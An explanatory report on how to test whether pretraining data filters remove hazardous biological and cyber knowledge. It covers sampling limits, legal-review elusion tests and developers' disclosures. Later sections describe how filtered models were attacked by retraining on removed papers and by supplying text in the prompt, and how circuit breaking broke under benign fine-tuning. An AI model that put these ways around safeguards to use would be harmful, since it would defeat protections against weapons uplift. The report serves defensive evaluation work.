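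The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. The error rate depends on which removals the platform counts. Suppose its software removes 10,000 posts, users appeal 500 of the removals, and reviewers restore 200 of those posts. The error rate is 40% of appealed removals but 2% of all removals. The true share of wrongful removals could be higher than 2%, because some people don't appeal.

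Neither figure includes harmful posts that the software missed. In the random sample from Bluesky, the platform had missed 88% of the violations, but a report on wrongful removals would have shown no errors because every post the platform had flagged was a real violation.

### Where the comparison breaks down

When a platform removes a post, the person who wrote it can object, and other users can report posts that the platform should have removed. Each complaint alerts the platform to a possible error. But when a developer leaves a web page out of a training corpus, the person who wrote it will probably never know. People who later use the model may notice that it is weak on vaccines, for example, but they can't tell which missing pages caused this.

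Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, argue that moderation depends on more than the text of the rules. Moderators discuss difficult cases, users appeal, and someone has to be accountable for the decision. They conclude that language models should only assist people with these decisions. People could not decide on every document in a pretraining corpus, but a developer could have specialists argue for restoring a sample of the removed documents before training begins.

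To find documents the filter missed, a developer needs a different substitute for complaints. Majumdar and colleagues took the 1,000 unflagged posts most similar in meaning to posts Bluesky had flagged, and judged 34.6% of them unsafe, about 13 times the rate in the random sample. A developer could likewise search a filtered corpus for documents similar to those the filter caught, but this would probably miss hazards of a kind the filter has never flagged.

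Platforms can also reverse their decisions one at a time, though the breast cancer case shows that restoring a post may not undo the harm. When a filter removes too much, a developer can partly repair the damage by training the model further on the wrongly removed text. Hazardous text that the filter missed is harder to deal with, because unlearning is easy to undo and nobody can recall an open-weight model.

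Filtering training data is easier than moderating a platform in some ways. A platform has to treat each user fairly, but a filter can remove thousands of scattered harmless pages with little effect if other pages contain the same facts. Filter builders can spend weeks revising the rules and scan the corpus again before training, while platforms often have to decide within a fraction of a second. Most web authors also have no reason to evade a hazard filter, unlike users who break a platform's rules and change their wording to avoid detection.

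Content moderation and hazard filtering differ most in what labellers have to judge. To make their policies clear enough for CoPE, Chakrabarti and colleagues left out anything that a reader could not determine from the text, such as the author's intentions or whether a claim was true. Labellers can't determine uplift from the text either, because it depends on the reader's skills and what else the reader can obtain. A hazard filter can use models like CoPE only after experts have replaced uplift with features visible in the text, and good results in moderation don't show that those features are the right ones.

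## How to test whether a filter matches its definition

Users report many of a platform's mistakes, but the developer of a hazard filter has to search for the filter's mistakes. Experts can read a sample of what the filter removed and count the harmless documents. Finding the hazardous documents it kept is much harder, because there may be only a few thousand among hundreds of millions.

### Checking the labels and the removed text

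Testing starts with the labels because every later score depends on them. Experts reread random samples of the documents labelled hazardous and those labelled harmless, and judge each document against the written definition instead of the decision rules. When they disagree with a label, they check whether the labeller broke a rule or the rule departs from the definition.

The experts should work without knowing a document's label or where it came from. *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery* (Grossman and Cormack, 2020), a guide to checking searches of legal documents, warns that knowing these things influences reviewers whatever their motives. It also suggests having two equally qualified teams label the same sample and treating one team's labels as the reference. If the filter matches the reference as well as the second team does, it is about as good as human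 review.

The next step is to build a test set from the real corpus. Suppose 41,000 of the corpus's 410 million documents are hazardous, or one in 10,000. A random sample of 10,000 would contain about one hazardous document. The developer therefore has to sample some kinds of document more heavily and then correct for this, for example by counting a document drawn with a probability of 1 in 100 as 100 documents. The correction works only if every document had some chance of being selected. The test set that O'Brien and colleagues built doesn't meet this condition, because it excluded web pages with fewer than two listed terms.

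To measure precision, experts read a random sample of the removed text. A sample of 400 documents gives the hazardous share to within about 5 percentage points. That margin is good enough if half the removed documents are hazardous, but too wide if one in a thousand is. The O'Brien keyword list removed about 34.5 million documents from the main corpus. If only 41,000 of them were hazardous, a sample of 400 would probably contain none. Experts could still use the sample to see which kinds of harmless text the filter removes most often.

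### Why missed documents are hard to count

To look for missed hazards, experts read a random sample of the documents the filter kept. Suppose they read n documents and find nothing hazardous. If a share q of the kept documents is hazardous, the chance of such a clean sample is

(1 − q)ⁿ

The 95% upper limit is the value of q at which this chance falls to 5%:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

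This is the "rule of three". Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who have never seen a particular complication and might assume it never happens. The result is an upper bound, not a best estimate. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that combining several such bounds makes the total even more pessimistic.

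The O'Brien list kept about 375 million documents. If a sample of 3,000 contained no hazardous documents, it would show with 95% confidence that at most 0.1% of the kept documents were hazardous. But 0.1% of 375 million is 375,000, about nine times the 41,000 in the example. Even if the filter had missed all 41,000, a sample of this size would contain none of them 72% of the time.

To show that the filter missed fewer than 10% of the hazardous documents, the developer would have to show that fewer than 4,100 remain. That is 0.0011% of the kept text, so the sample would need

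3 / 0.000011 ≈ 275,000

documents, all of them clean. At two minutes each, one expert would need more than four working years. Many good filters would fail the test anyway. If a filter had missed only 5% of the hazardous documents, a sample of this size would contain at least one of them 78% of the time.

Reading more of the removed text can't put a useful limit on how much hazardous text the filter missed. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves this with two hypothetical corpora that have identical removed text. All the kept text is harmless in one corpus and hazardous in the other, but labels on the removed text would be the same for both.

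They also prove a lower limit on the work. Suppose an audit must wrongly pass a filter with m or more misses at most 5% of the time, and correctly pass a filter with no misses at least 95% of the time. In the second case it must read, on average, at least

0.9 × kept documents / m

of the kept documents. With m = 4,100, that is about 82,000. The limit holds even if the auditor uses each verdict to decide what to read next, so no clever order of reading can bring the number down to a few thousand.

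These methods work much better when the target is common. In an example from Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, a tool selects 30,000 of 100,000 sentences. Reviewers read 500 of the selected sentences and find 100 relevant ones, then read 300 of the unselected sentences and find none. From these 800 labels, they can conclude with 95% confidence that the tool's recall is at least 85%. A single relevant sentence among the 300 would have reduced that lower bound to about 79%.

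### Elusion tests in legal document review

Lawyers have argued for years over how to test this kind of filter. In a lawsuit, each side may have to hand over every document relevant to the other's requests, and a company's email can run to millions of messages. Lawyers use keyword searches and classifiers to decide which documents people should read, and the court may want evidence that the search did not miss too many relevant documents.

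A common check is an elusion test, in which reviewers read a sample of the discarded documents. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) defines elusion as the share of discarded documents that are relevant. In the patent case Deal Genius v. O2COOL, a sample of 2,397 of the 590,706 discarded documents contained two relevant ones, according to a ruling on FindLaw. That suggests the search missed about 490 relevant documents, with a 95% range of about 60 to 1,800.

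Grossman and Cormack argue that elusion alone conveys no useful information. If 1% of a collection is relevant, a search that finds nothing has an elusion of only 1%. They also describe a 1985 experiment by Blair and Maron, in which lawyers and paralegals searched documents about a train accident until they believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant ones. On average they had found 20%, although precision was 79%. Grossman and Cormack warn that people often mistake high precision for high recall.

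*There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size*, an article from ACEDS, an association of legal document specialists, defends elusion tests. It points out that when relevant documents are rare, estimating recall from a random sample of the whole collection requires a lot of reading. An elusion test is easier to run and interpret.

The test can also miss errors made at other stages. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* gives a hypothetical example with five million documents. A classifier chose one million for people to read, and reviewers then checked a sample from each group:

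| Group | Documents | Sample | Relevant in sample | Estimated relevant |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Read and marked relevant | 250,000 | 500 | 450 | 225,000 |
| Read and marked irrelevant | 750,000 | 500 | 200 | 300,000 |
| Never read | 4,000,000 | 2,000 | 40 | 80,000 |

An elusion test samples only the last group and assumes that the readers made no mistakes, which gives a recall of 250,000 / 330,000, or 76%. All three samples together give a recall of 225,000 / 605,000, or 37%. The article comes from someone who advises plaintiffs, who benefit from stricter checks, but it cites a real case with a similar gap. In June 2026 the law firm Redgrave reported a review that scored 100% on an elusion test, while a blind expert check of the whole collection put recall at 64%.

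Courts have started to require the fuller check. A 2018 court order in a lawsuit over chicken prices called for samples from all the groups, and in 2025 a judge in a case about insulin prices rejected a proposal to rely on elusion alone. Grossman and Cormack adapted their protocol from the 2018 order. It samples 400 documents marked relevant, 400 that readers rejected and 1,600 that the classifier discarded, plus 1,600 from any that a keyword search had already excluded. An expert reads them all in shuffled order without knowing which group each came from.

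A filter that runs a keyword list and then a classifier sorts documents into three groups: those the list never flagged, those the list flagged but the classifier cleared, and those the filter removed. Testing only the classifier would leave out the first group. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) criticises vendors and commentators in legal review for suggesting that only the classifier needs testing, and not keyword searches or human reading.

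Legal practice also shows why a developer shouldn't keep testing until the filter passes. Lewis and colleagues imagine a collection in which every document is relevant. Reviewers draw a random sample of 10, then search the whole collection and stop as soon as they find five of the 10, believing they have found half the collection. On average they have found only about 45%, because they sometimes find those five early by chance. A developer who lowers a threshold until a test sample shows 90% recall, then reports that figure, makes the same mistake.

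Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari therefore require the developer to fix the filter before anyone looks at the audit labels. If the filter fails, the developer can use those labels to improve it but needs a new sample for the next audit. One efficient way to compare thresholds is to fix a list of them and a limit on missed documents in advance, test the filter that removes the most first, and move to less aggressive ones until one fails. The developer then uses the last filter that passed. The chance of wrongly approving a filter stays at 5% however many thresholds are on the list.

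### Better ways to look for misses

A developer who can't read 275,000 documents can sample more heavily where misses are likely. Suppose that 5 million of the 375 million kept documents scored just below the threshold, and experts find six hazardous ones in a sample of 3,000 from this group. The estimated number missed in the group is

5,000,000 × 6 / 3,000 = 10,000

or about a quarter of the 41,000. A sample of 3,000 from all the kept documents would include only about 40 from this group and would probably contain none of those 10,000.

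This design finds misses efficiently, but it doesn't measure how many of the other 370 million documents are hazardous. Even if a separate sample of 3,000 of those contained no hazardous documents, there could still be 370,000 among the rest. To claim high recall, the developer has to assume that almost all low-scoring text is harmless, which is part of what the test was meant to check.

Another way to estimate a filter's recall is to run a second detector, such as a search tool, over the whole corpus, including the text the filter removed. Ecologists estimate animal populations similarly, by marking the animals they catch and then counting the marked ones in a second catch. Suppose the second detector finds 200 documents that experts confirm as hazardous, and the filter had removed 160 of them. The filter's estimated recall is 160 / 200, or 80%.

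The estimate assumes that the filter and the second detector succeed independently. Suppose half the hazardous documents are research papers, which each detector finds 90% of the time, and half are plain-language texts, which each finds 10% of the time. The filter's true recall is 50%. But 90% of the documents the second detector finds will be research papers, so the estimate will be 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 10%, or 82%. The second detector should therefore differ from the filter as much as possible. If the filter was trained on virology papers, the second detector could be a team of experts searching for instructions written by amateurs. More detectors can help, but each additional one has fewer undiscovered hazards left to find, so its contribution is harder to measure.

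A third method is to plant documents that experts already know to be hazardous and count how many the filter removes. This takes far fewer documents because all of them are hazardous. If the filter removes all of 29 planted documents, the developer can be 95% confident that it misses no more than 10% of documents like them. With 299, the limit falls to 1%. Sending the planted documents through the whole process also tests the steps before scoring, such as extracting text from web pages and cutting long documents into chunks. Before training, the developer must remove any planted documents that the filter missed.

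The figure applies to the whole corpus only if the planted documents are a random sample of its hazardous documents, and a developer who could draw such a sample would have little need for the test. If the planted papers come from the same collection as the seed documents, almost any classifier will look good. It is better to have experts who haven't seen the filter choose the documents, with quotas for forum posts, lecture notes, translations and other formats.

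The developer can also plant altered copies of documents, such as paraphrases, misspelled versions or text with scanning errors. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari suggest recording how often at least one copy of a document gets through the filter, as well as the average share of copies that do. The first figure matters more if the model could learn the material from a single copy. Both figures apply only to the kinds of alteration the developer tried.

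None of these methods measures how much a missed document matters. Grossman and Cormack note that most relevant documents in a typical search are similar and may be only marginally important, while a few unusual ones can be very important. They recommend extra searches for varied examples and consider a review deficient if it systematically excludes an important type of document, whatever its recall. A hazard filter with 95% recall could still miss every document on the step of a weapons project that is hardest to learn elsewhere.

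### When the experts are wrong

All these calculations depend on the experts labeling correctly. Grossman and Cormack's rule of thumb is that two equally qualified reviewers label the same documents differently about 30% of the time. Experts on a hazard may do better with clear decision rules, but they will still make mistakes.

If they recognise at least a share s of the hazardous documents they read, the corrected upper limit is

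limit on missed share = limit from the experts' labels / s

If the experts recognize only 70% of the hazardous documents they read (s = 70%), finding none in a sample of 3,000 limits the missed share to 0.14% instead of 0.1%, or about 536,000 documents instead of 375,000. The developer can estimate s by adding some known hazardous documents to the experts' sample without telling them which ones.

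False alarms, by contrast, inflate the estimate of missed documents. Each document in a sample of 3,000 represents 125,000 of the 375 million. If experts wrongly flag one harmless document in 1,000, they will flag about three in the sample, and the developer will estimate 375,000 missed documents when there may be none. A second expert should check every document the first one flags, which takes little time because there are so few.

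False alarms in the removed text are more dangerous because they make the filter seem to have caught more than it did, which raises its estimated recall. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari point out that to correct for this, the developer needs to know both s and how often the experts wrongly flag harmless text.

### Paired texts and separate results

Random samples show how often a filter is wrong, but not always why. Paired texts help by changing one property at a time. In one kind of pair, only the hazard changes. For example, one version might leave out the prohibited detail, and the filter should remove only the complete version. In the other kind, the hazard stays the same and something irrelevant changes, such as the format, the language or whether the author uses a virus's common or scientific name. The filter should treat both versions alike.

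Suppose a developer tests 200 pairs of the first kind, with these results:

| | Keeps version without detail | Removes version without detail |
|---|---:|---:|
| Removes complete version | 60 | 110 |
| Keeps complete version | 25 | 5 |

The filter removed 170 of the 200 complete versions, a recall of 85%. But it also removed 115 of the harmless versions, and it treated both versions the same in 135 pairs, so it is probably responding mostly to the subject matter.

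The safest way to make these pairs is to delete detail from existing documents, because adding detail would create new hazardous text. But deletions can leave clues, such as a shorter text or a sentence that breaks off. Replacing the deleted passage with harmless text of similar length and style reduces these clues. An expert should then confirm that the edited version no longer meets the definition. Because the developer chose the pairs, the 85% is not an estimate of recall in the corpus.

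The developer should also report results separately for each source, language and format, because a good average can hide a group on which the filter fails. This requires more reading. To have 95% confidence that the missed share in one group is below 1%, the developer needs to read 299 documents from it and find them all clean. To have the same confidence in ten such limits at once, the developer needs 528 clean documents from each group, or 5,280 in all. For a small group with few hazardous documents, planted examples may be the only practical test.

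### Records for an outside auditor

An outside auditor can repeat these tests only if the developer has kept the right records:

| Record | What the auditor can check |
|---|---|
| Each dated version of the definition and decision rules | Whether labellers used the current rules |
| Seed documents, their labels and who or what assigned them | Whether the labels match the definition |
| Keyword list, classifier weights, grader model and prompt | Whether the same tools give the same scores |
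| Thresholds and the dates on which the developer set them | Whether the developer chose them before seeing the audit results |
| An exact copy of the corpus before filtering | Whether the sample came from the right text |
| A log of each document's keyword matches, scores and outcome | Whether the filter followed its own rules |
| Sampling method and every expert's original verdict | Whether the estimates follow from the labels |

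A developer can easily forget to keep a copy of the unfiltered corpus. If the developer deletes the removed text, nobody can measure the filter's precision later, because web pages change too often for an auditor to collect them again. But the copy gathers the hazardous text in one place, so the developer has to guard it.

The auditor, not the developer, should choose the sample. The developer first gives the auditor a cryptographic hash of the log, a short code computed from the whole file that would change if anyone altered an entry. The developer then can't change the log without being detected after learning which documents the auditor will read. The auditor picks documents at random and reads them on the developer's premises or in another secure location.

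Legal review offers a model for reporting the results. Under Grossman and Cormack's protocol, the other side receives a table of each sampled document's identification number, group and expert verdict. Confidential communications with lawyers are withheld but still count in the recall estimate. An auditor of a hazard filter could likewise publish the sample sizes, error counts and agreement between experts, and describe the hazardous documents only by broad type.

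Even without the text of the removed pages, a published list of their addresses would direct readers to hazardous material, because many training corpora come from the public web. Publishing a separate hash for each removed page would be little better, because anyone with a copy of the same pages could compute the hashes and match them. Publishing a single hash of the whole log avoids this. The documents that the filter missed need the most protection, since they show what kinds of hazardous text can still get into the training data.

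## What developers have shown about filters in use

A developer can use evidence about its filter to support a broader claim about the finished model, for example that it can't give much help with a biological weapon. Developers usually make such a claim in a safety case, which O'Brien and colleagues describe as a structured, evidence-based argument that a system's risk is acceptable. Some safety cases rest on safeguards around a capable model, such as monitors that block dangerous conversations. Filters are mainly useful for safety cases that rest on inability, meaning that the model couldn't provide the help even if someone removed its safeguards.

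### Four claims that have to hold

An argument from inability that relies on a filter needs four claims to be true:

1. The hazard definition covers the knowledge that would make the model dangerous.
2. The filter removes the text that meets the definition.
3. The filter ran on everything the model learned from.
4. The model did not gain the ability in some other way.

Gaps in the first three claims compound. Suppose the definition covers 90% of the dangerous text, the filter finds 90% of what the definition covers, and developers ran it on 90% of the training data. If the gaps are independent, the filter removes 0.9³, or about 73%, of the dangerous text, and the model trains on the other 27%.

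The third claim matters because developers add data at many points. After pretraining, they fine-tune the model and use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. They also use older models to write synthetic training text. If an older model learned from unfiltered data, its text can pass some hazardous knowledge on to the new model.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on contractors' chats for eleven months. Those classifiers screen conversations with a finished model, not training data, but a data filter could also miss an entire source, and testing its accuracy on other sources would not reveal the gap.

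The fourth claim is the hardest to support by examining the filter. A model might work out the missing knowledge from harmless text, practise a dangerous skill during reinforcement learning, or find what it needs with a search tool. The developer has to test the finished model for these possibilities. These tests cover only some questions and methods of attack, so the first three claims still matter because they give a reason to expect the same result on untested questions.

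### What developers disclose about their filters

In the model card for gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models released in August 2025, OpenAI states that it filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". It reused filters from GPT-4o, which was released in 2024, so it can't have built them from the thresholds in its 2025 Preparedness Framework. They may still remove much of the text that filters built from those thresholds would.

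*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), OpenAI's study of what attackers could do with gpt-oss, reports that the company cut several biology datasets roughly in half. This is a much weaker measure than filtering. If OpenAI removed half the documents at random, a fact that appeared in five of them would have a 97% chance of surviving in at least one. The fact would appear less often in the training data, which could still make it harder for the model to learn.

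At about the same time, O'Brien and colleagues reviewed public statements on filtering by companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. None of the statements gave precise details of what the company had filtered, how much, by what method, or how it had judged the result.

The newest documents from OpenAI and Anthropic do not fill these gaps. The short section on training data in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives only one purpose for filtering, which is to reduce personal information. In the same section for the earlier GPT-5.6, OpenAI called its filtering "rigorous" but was no more specific about hazards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists "deduplication and classification" among the company's methods of cleaning and filtering data, but its section on training data doesn't explain what the classification detects. Either company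 may use a hazard filter that it doesn't describe.

The Chinese company Moonshot has been more open about the effect of its filtering. Baptista (2026), in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, reports that the company removed cyber-related data from the training corpus of Kimi K3.1 Pro and from its reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated settings in which the model practises tasks. On Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version trained without these measures.

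The table compares these accounts with the two research studies of hazard filters. The Kimi entry is based on Baptista's report.

| Model or study | Definition | Method | Amount removed | Filter's error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss | Subject named | Filters reused from GPT-4o | Not given | Not given |
| GPT-6 Astra | Not given | General description | Not given | Not given |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Not given | "Classification" | Not given | Not given |
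| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Subject named | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Chen and colleagues | Type of weapon, with a link to example rules | Described | Not given | On synthetic documents |
| O'Brien and colleagues | Six test topics | Described in full | Given | On a test set |

Moonshot's comparison is useful because the test required the model to carry out a task, and because a similar model without the measures shows how much difference they made. The filtered model failed twice as often, but it still succeeded on about four-fifths of the test and beat its predecessor. The filter may have missed a lot of text about hacking, or a model may be able to learn to exploit software from ordinary code, which Moonshot kept. We can't tell from the score whether the second claim or the fourth failed, or how much of the drop came from filtering the corpus and how much from changing the practice tasks.

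Moonshot said it aimed to avoid releasing open weights that extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Whether a release meets that aim depends on what other models can do, so a labeller couldn't use the aim to decide which documents to remove.

Anthropic judges that Claude Mythos 5.1 has reached the first of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. Whatever its data filter removed, Anthropic therefore could not argue that the model is safe because it is unable to help with such weapons. Instead, it relies on safeguards that block dangerous requests to Fable 5.1, which has the same weights, and gives only vetted users direct access to Mythos 5.1.

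Stella Biderman, one of O'Brien's co-authors, said in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) that the industry is secretive because companies want to protect their pretraining methods from competitors and worry about copyright claims. Neither is a strong reason to withhold error rates, because a company could publish its hazard definition, the share of text it removed and the results of an expert check without naming its sources. Safety is a better reason for keeping some details private. O'Brien and colleagues released their code and models but withheld their dataset of filtered text as a precaution.

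### What the EU's form reveals

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU to publish a summary of their training data on a standard form. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) shows how little a company has to disclose about a hazard filter.

The form has a field for a general description of the measures taken to remove illegal content. OpenAI answered that these may include keyword rules, classifiers and hash-matching, which compares files with digital fingerprints of known illegal ones. But publishing a virology paper is usually legal, even if the paper would help someone make a weapon, so a company can complete this field without mentioning hazardous knowledge. The company could describe a hazard filter in an optional field for other information about data processing, where OpenAI entered "N/A". The EU's code of practice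 for general-purpose AI appears on the form only in a question about copyright.

The form is more useful for the third claim, because it makes the company list its sources of data. OpenAI describes the whole body of training text as filtered for quality and safety, but its entries for individual sources vary:

| Source | Filtering that OpenAI mentions for this source |
|---|---|
| Public datasets, including the web archive Common Crawl | Quality, safety, personal information |
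| Web pages from its own crawler | Quality, safety, sites known for piracy |
| Private datasets from other organisations | None |
| Users' interactions with products such as ChatGPT | Personal information |
| Synthetic data from GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and other models | None |
| Data created by OpenAI, its vendors and hired professionals | None |

An auditor would want to check the blank entries first, although they don't prove that OpenAI left those sources unfiltered. The training data also included more than a billion images, some of them containing text. A filter that reads only text would miss a hazardous diagram, and would miss words in an image unless the developer extracted them. OpenAI also collected some data as late as August 6, 2026, four weeks before it released the model in the EU, and a developer in a hurry could easily add a late batch without filtering it.

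### One collection of papers in five roles

Outsiders have so little information about the filters themselves that they have to rely on tests of finished models. O'Brien and colleagues also relied on such tests, inferring their own filter's recall from the filtered models' low WMDP scores.

This inference is partly circular, because the team used the WMDP "forget" papers at almost every step:

| Step | How the papers were used |
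|---|---|
| Keyword list | A language model extracted terms from them |
| Classifier | They supplied hazardous seed documents |
| Test of knowledge | Experts had written WMDP questions from some of them |
| Further training | The team trained filtered models on them |
| Test with supplied text | A language model wrote new questions from their abstracts |

A filter that learns to recognise these papers will also remove similar text, including much of what a model needs to answer questions based on the papers. The low scores are still evidence of recall on the WMDP topics, because the corpus contained text on those topics from many sources, and the models would probably have learned more of the answers if the filter had missed most of it.

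The scores reveal much less about dangerous text on other subjects. Suppose 60% of the dangerous text in a corpus is on the tested topics, and the filter catches 98% of that but only 10% of the rest. Its overall recall is

0.6 × 98% + 0.4 × 10% ≈ 63%

yet its WMDP score could be as low as that of a filter with 98% recall on everything. Low scores are also no evidence of precision, since a filter that deleted all of biology would produce them too.

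The experiment by Chen and colleagues has a similar overlap, since both the harmful test documents and the final test of the models came from WMDP questions. Yet the tool that did best on the documents made the filter worse, so tests drawn from the same source can still disagree.

A developer could reduce the circularity by having experts write new questions from the hazard definition without seeing the seed documents. Some questions should cover subjects that fall under the definition but are missing from the seeds. If filtering lowers scores on the seed topics but not on the missing ones, the filter probably matches its seeds more closely than it matches the definition.

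### Questions that models can answer without reading them

WMDP scores can also be misleading because some questions can be answered from the answer choices alone. O'Brien and colleagues gave three language models only the answer choices, and all three got the same 405 of the 1,273 biology questions right. If the models had guessed at random, all three would have been right on only about 20 questions (1,273 / 4³).

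A model could therefore score well without knowing any biology. If it found the right answer to all 405 and guessed on the other 868, its expected score would be

(405 + 868 / 4) / 1,273 ≈ 49%

O'Brien and colleagues trained their models only until the models passed 50% on the full test, so that score alone is weak evidence that the unfiltered model knew the subject. The unfiltered model's score of 43% on the reduced set of 868 questions is better evidence, since random guessing would give 25%.

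Even in the reduced set, models may be able to answer some questions without the relevant knowledge. The team's filters removed between a third and a half of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing in the multiple-choice format, and at least 84% in the completion format. The team also tried to bring out hidden knowledge by altering the models' internal activations. This worked surprisingly well on multiple-choice questions but not on completion questions, and the team suspects that the models had learned general tricks for choosing between answers. If so, the multiple-choice scores understate how much knowledge the filters removed.

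Neither format tests whether a model could help with a real project. O'Brien and colleagues note that helping with one may require other abilities, such as interpreting images and using tools.

### Training the removed subject back in

A low score might mean that a model never learned a subject, or that it learned the subject but fails to show it. To find out which, O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered models on all 24,453 forget papers, in two passes totaling 305 million tokens and up to 10,000 training steps (weight updates). The models' scores could rise, but they stayed well below the unfiltered model's. Earlier safeguards, added after pretraining, had typically failed within a few hundred steps.

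The result is more convincing because the papers given to the models included some that experts had used to write the test questions, and the models still did not catch up.

The team also trained the models on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biological threats. The filtered models' scores did not change, but the same training quickly broke down the protection of models that relied on circuit breaking, a method that trains a model to scramble its internal processing of harmful text. Circuit breaking had apparently hidden the knowledge without removing it from the weights, while the filtered models had little to recover.

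These results support the second claim better than a low score does, because they make it less likely that the filter left a lot of relevant text in the corpus. But they apply only to the WMDP topics, and they are not evidence of precision, since a model that had never read any biology would probably take even longer to catch up.

The attack was also small. Its 305 million tokens were about 0.06% of the 550 billion used to train each model, and a run took 17 hours on two high-end chips. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can run 100 steps could cheaply run thousands more. They expect finding good text to be an attacker's main difficulty and cite the cost of creating WMDP, but that cost includes writing questions an attacker wouldn't need. Collecting truly hazardous text may be harder than collecting proxy papers, though nobody has measured how much of it an attacker would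 need. Finding data is not always an obstacle, since the filtered protein models were retrained cheaply.

Chen and colleagues left this kind of test to future work, so their results don't show how long their filter's effect would last.

### Giving the model the missing text

Filtered models can also use information in a prompt that they never learned in training. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of forget papers. Each question was meant to be hard for a non-expert to answer alone but trivial with the abstract. When the prompt included the abstract, both the filtered models and the unfiltered model did well.

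This result weakens the fourth claim for any model whose users can give it documents or a search tool. It doesn't mean that the filter departed from its definition, because a model trained with a perfect filter could do the same if it could read and knew some general biology.

Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it resist answering even when the abstract was in the prompt. But none of the team's defences, alone or combined, withstood an attacker who first trained the model on the subject and then supplied the text.

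A company that keeps its model's weights private could make use of this weakness. O'Brien and colleagues suggest storing dual-use documents in a database that the model can search only when working for a trusted user.

In 2025, the team argued that supplying text to an open-weight model adds little risk, because a person with a search tool could find and read the same documents without the model. This argument is more plausible for a chatbot summarising one abstract than for an agent that can search hundreds of papers, combine their findings and work on a problem for hours. One of the study's researchers has since called the argument a mistake, because agents now speed up even work that their users know how to do. To argue today that a filtered model can't help an attacker, a developer would have to test it with the search tools and documents that an attacker could give it.
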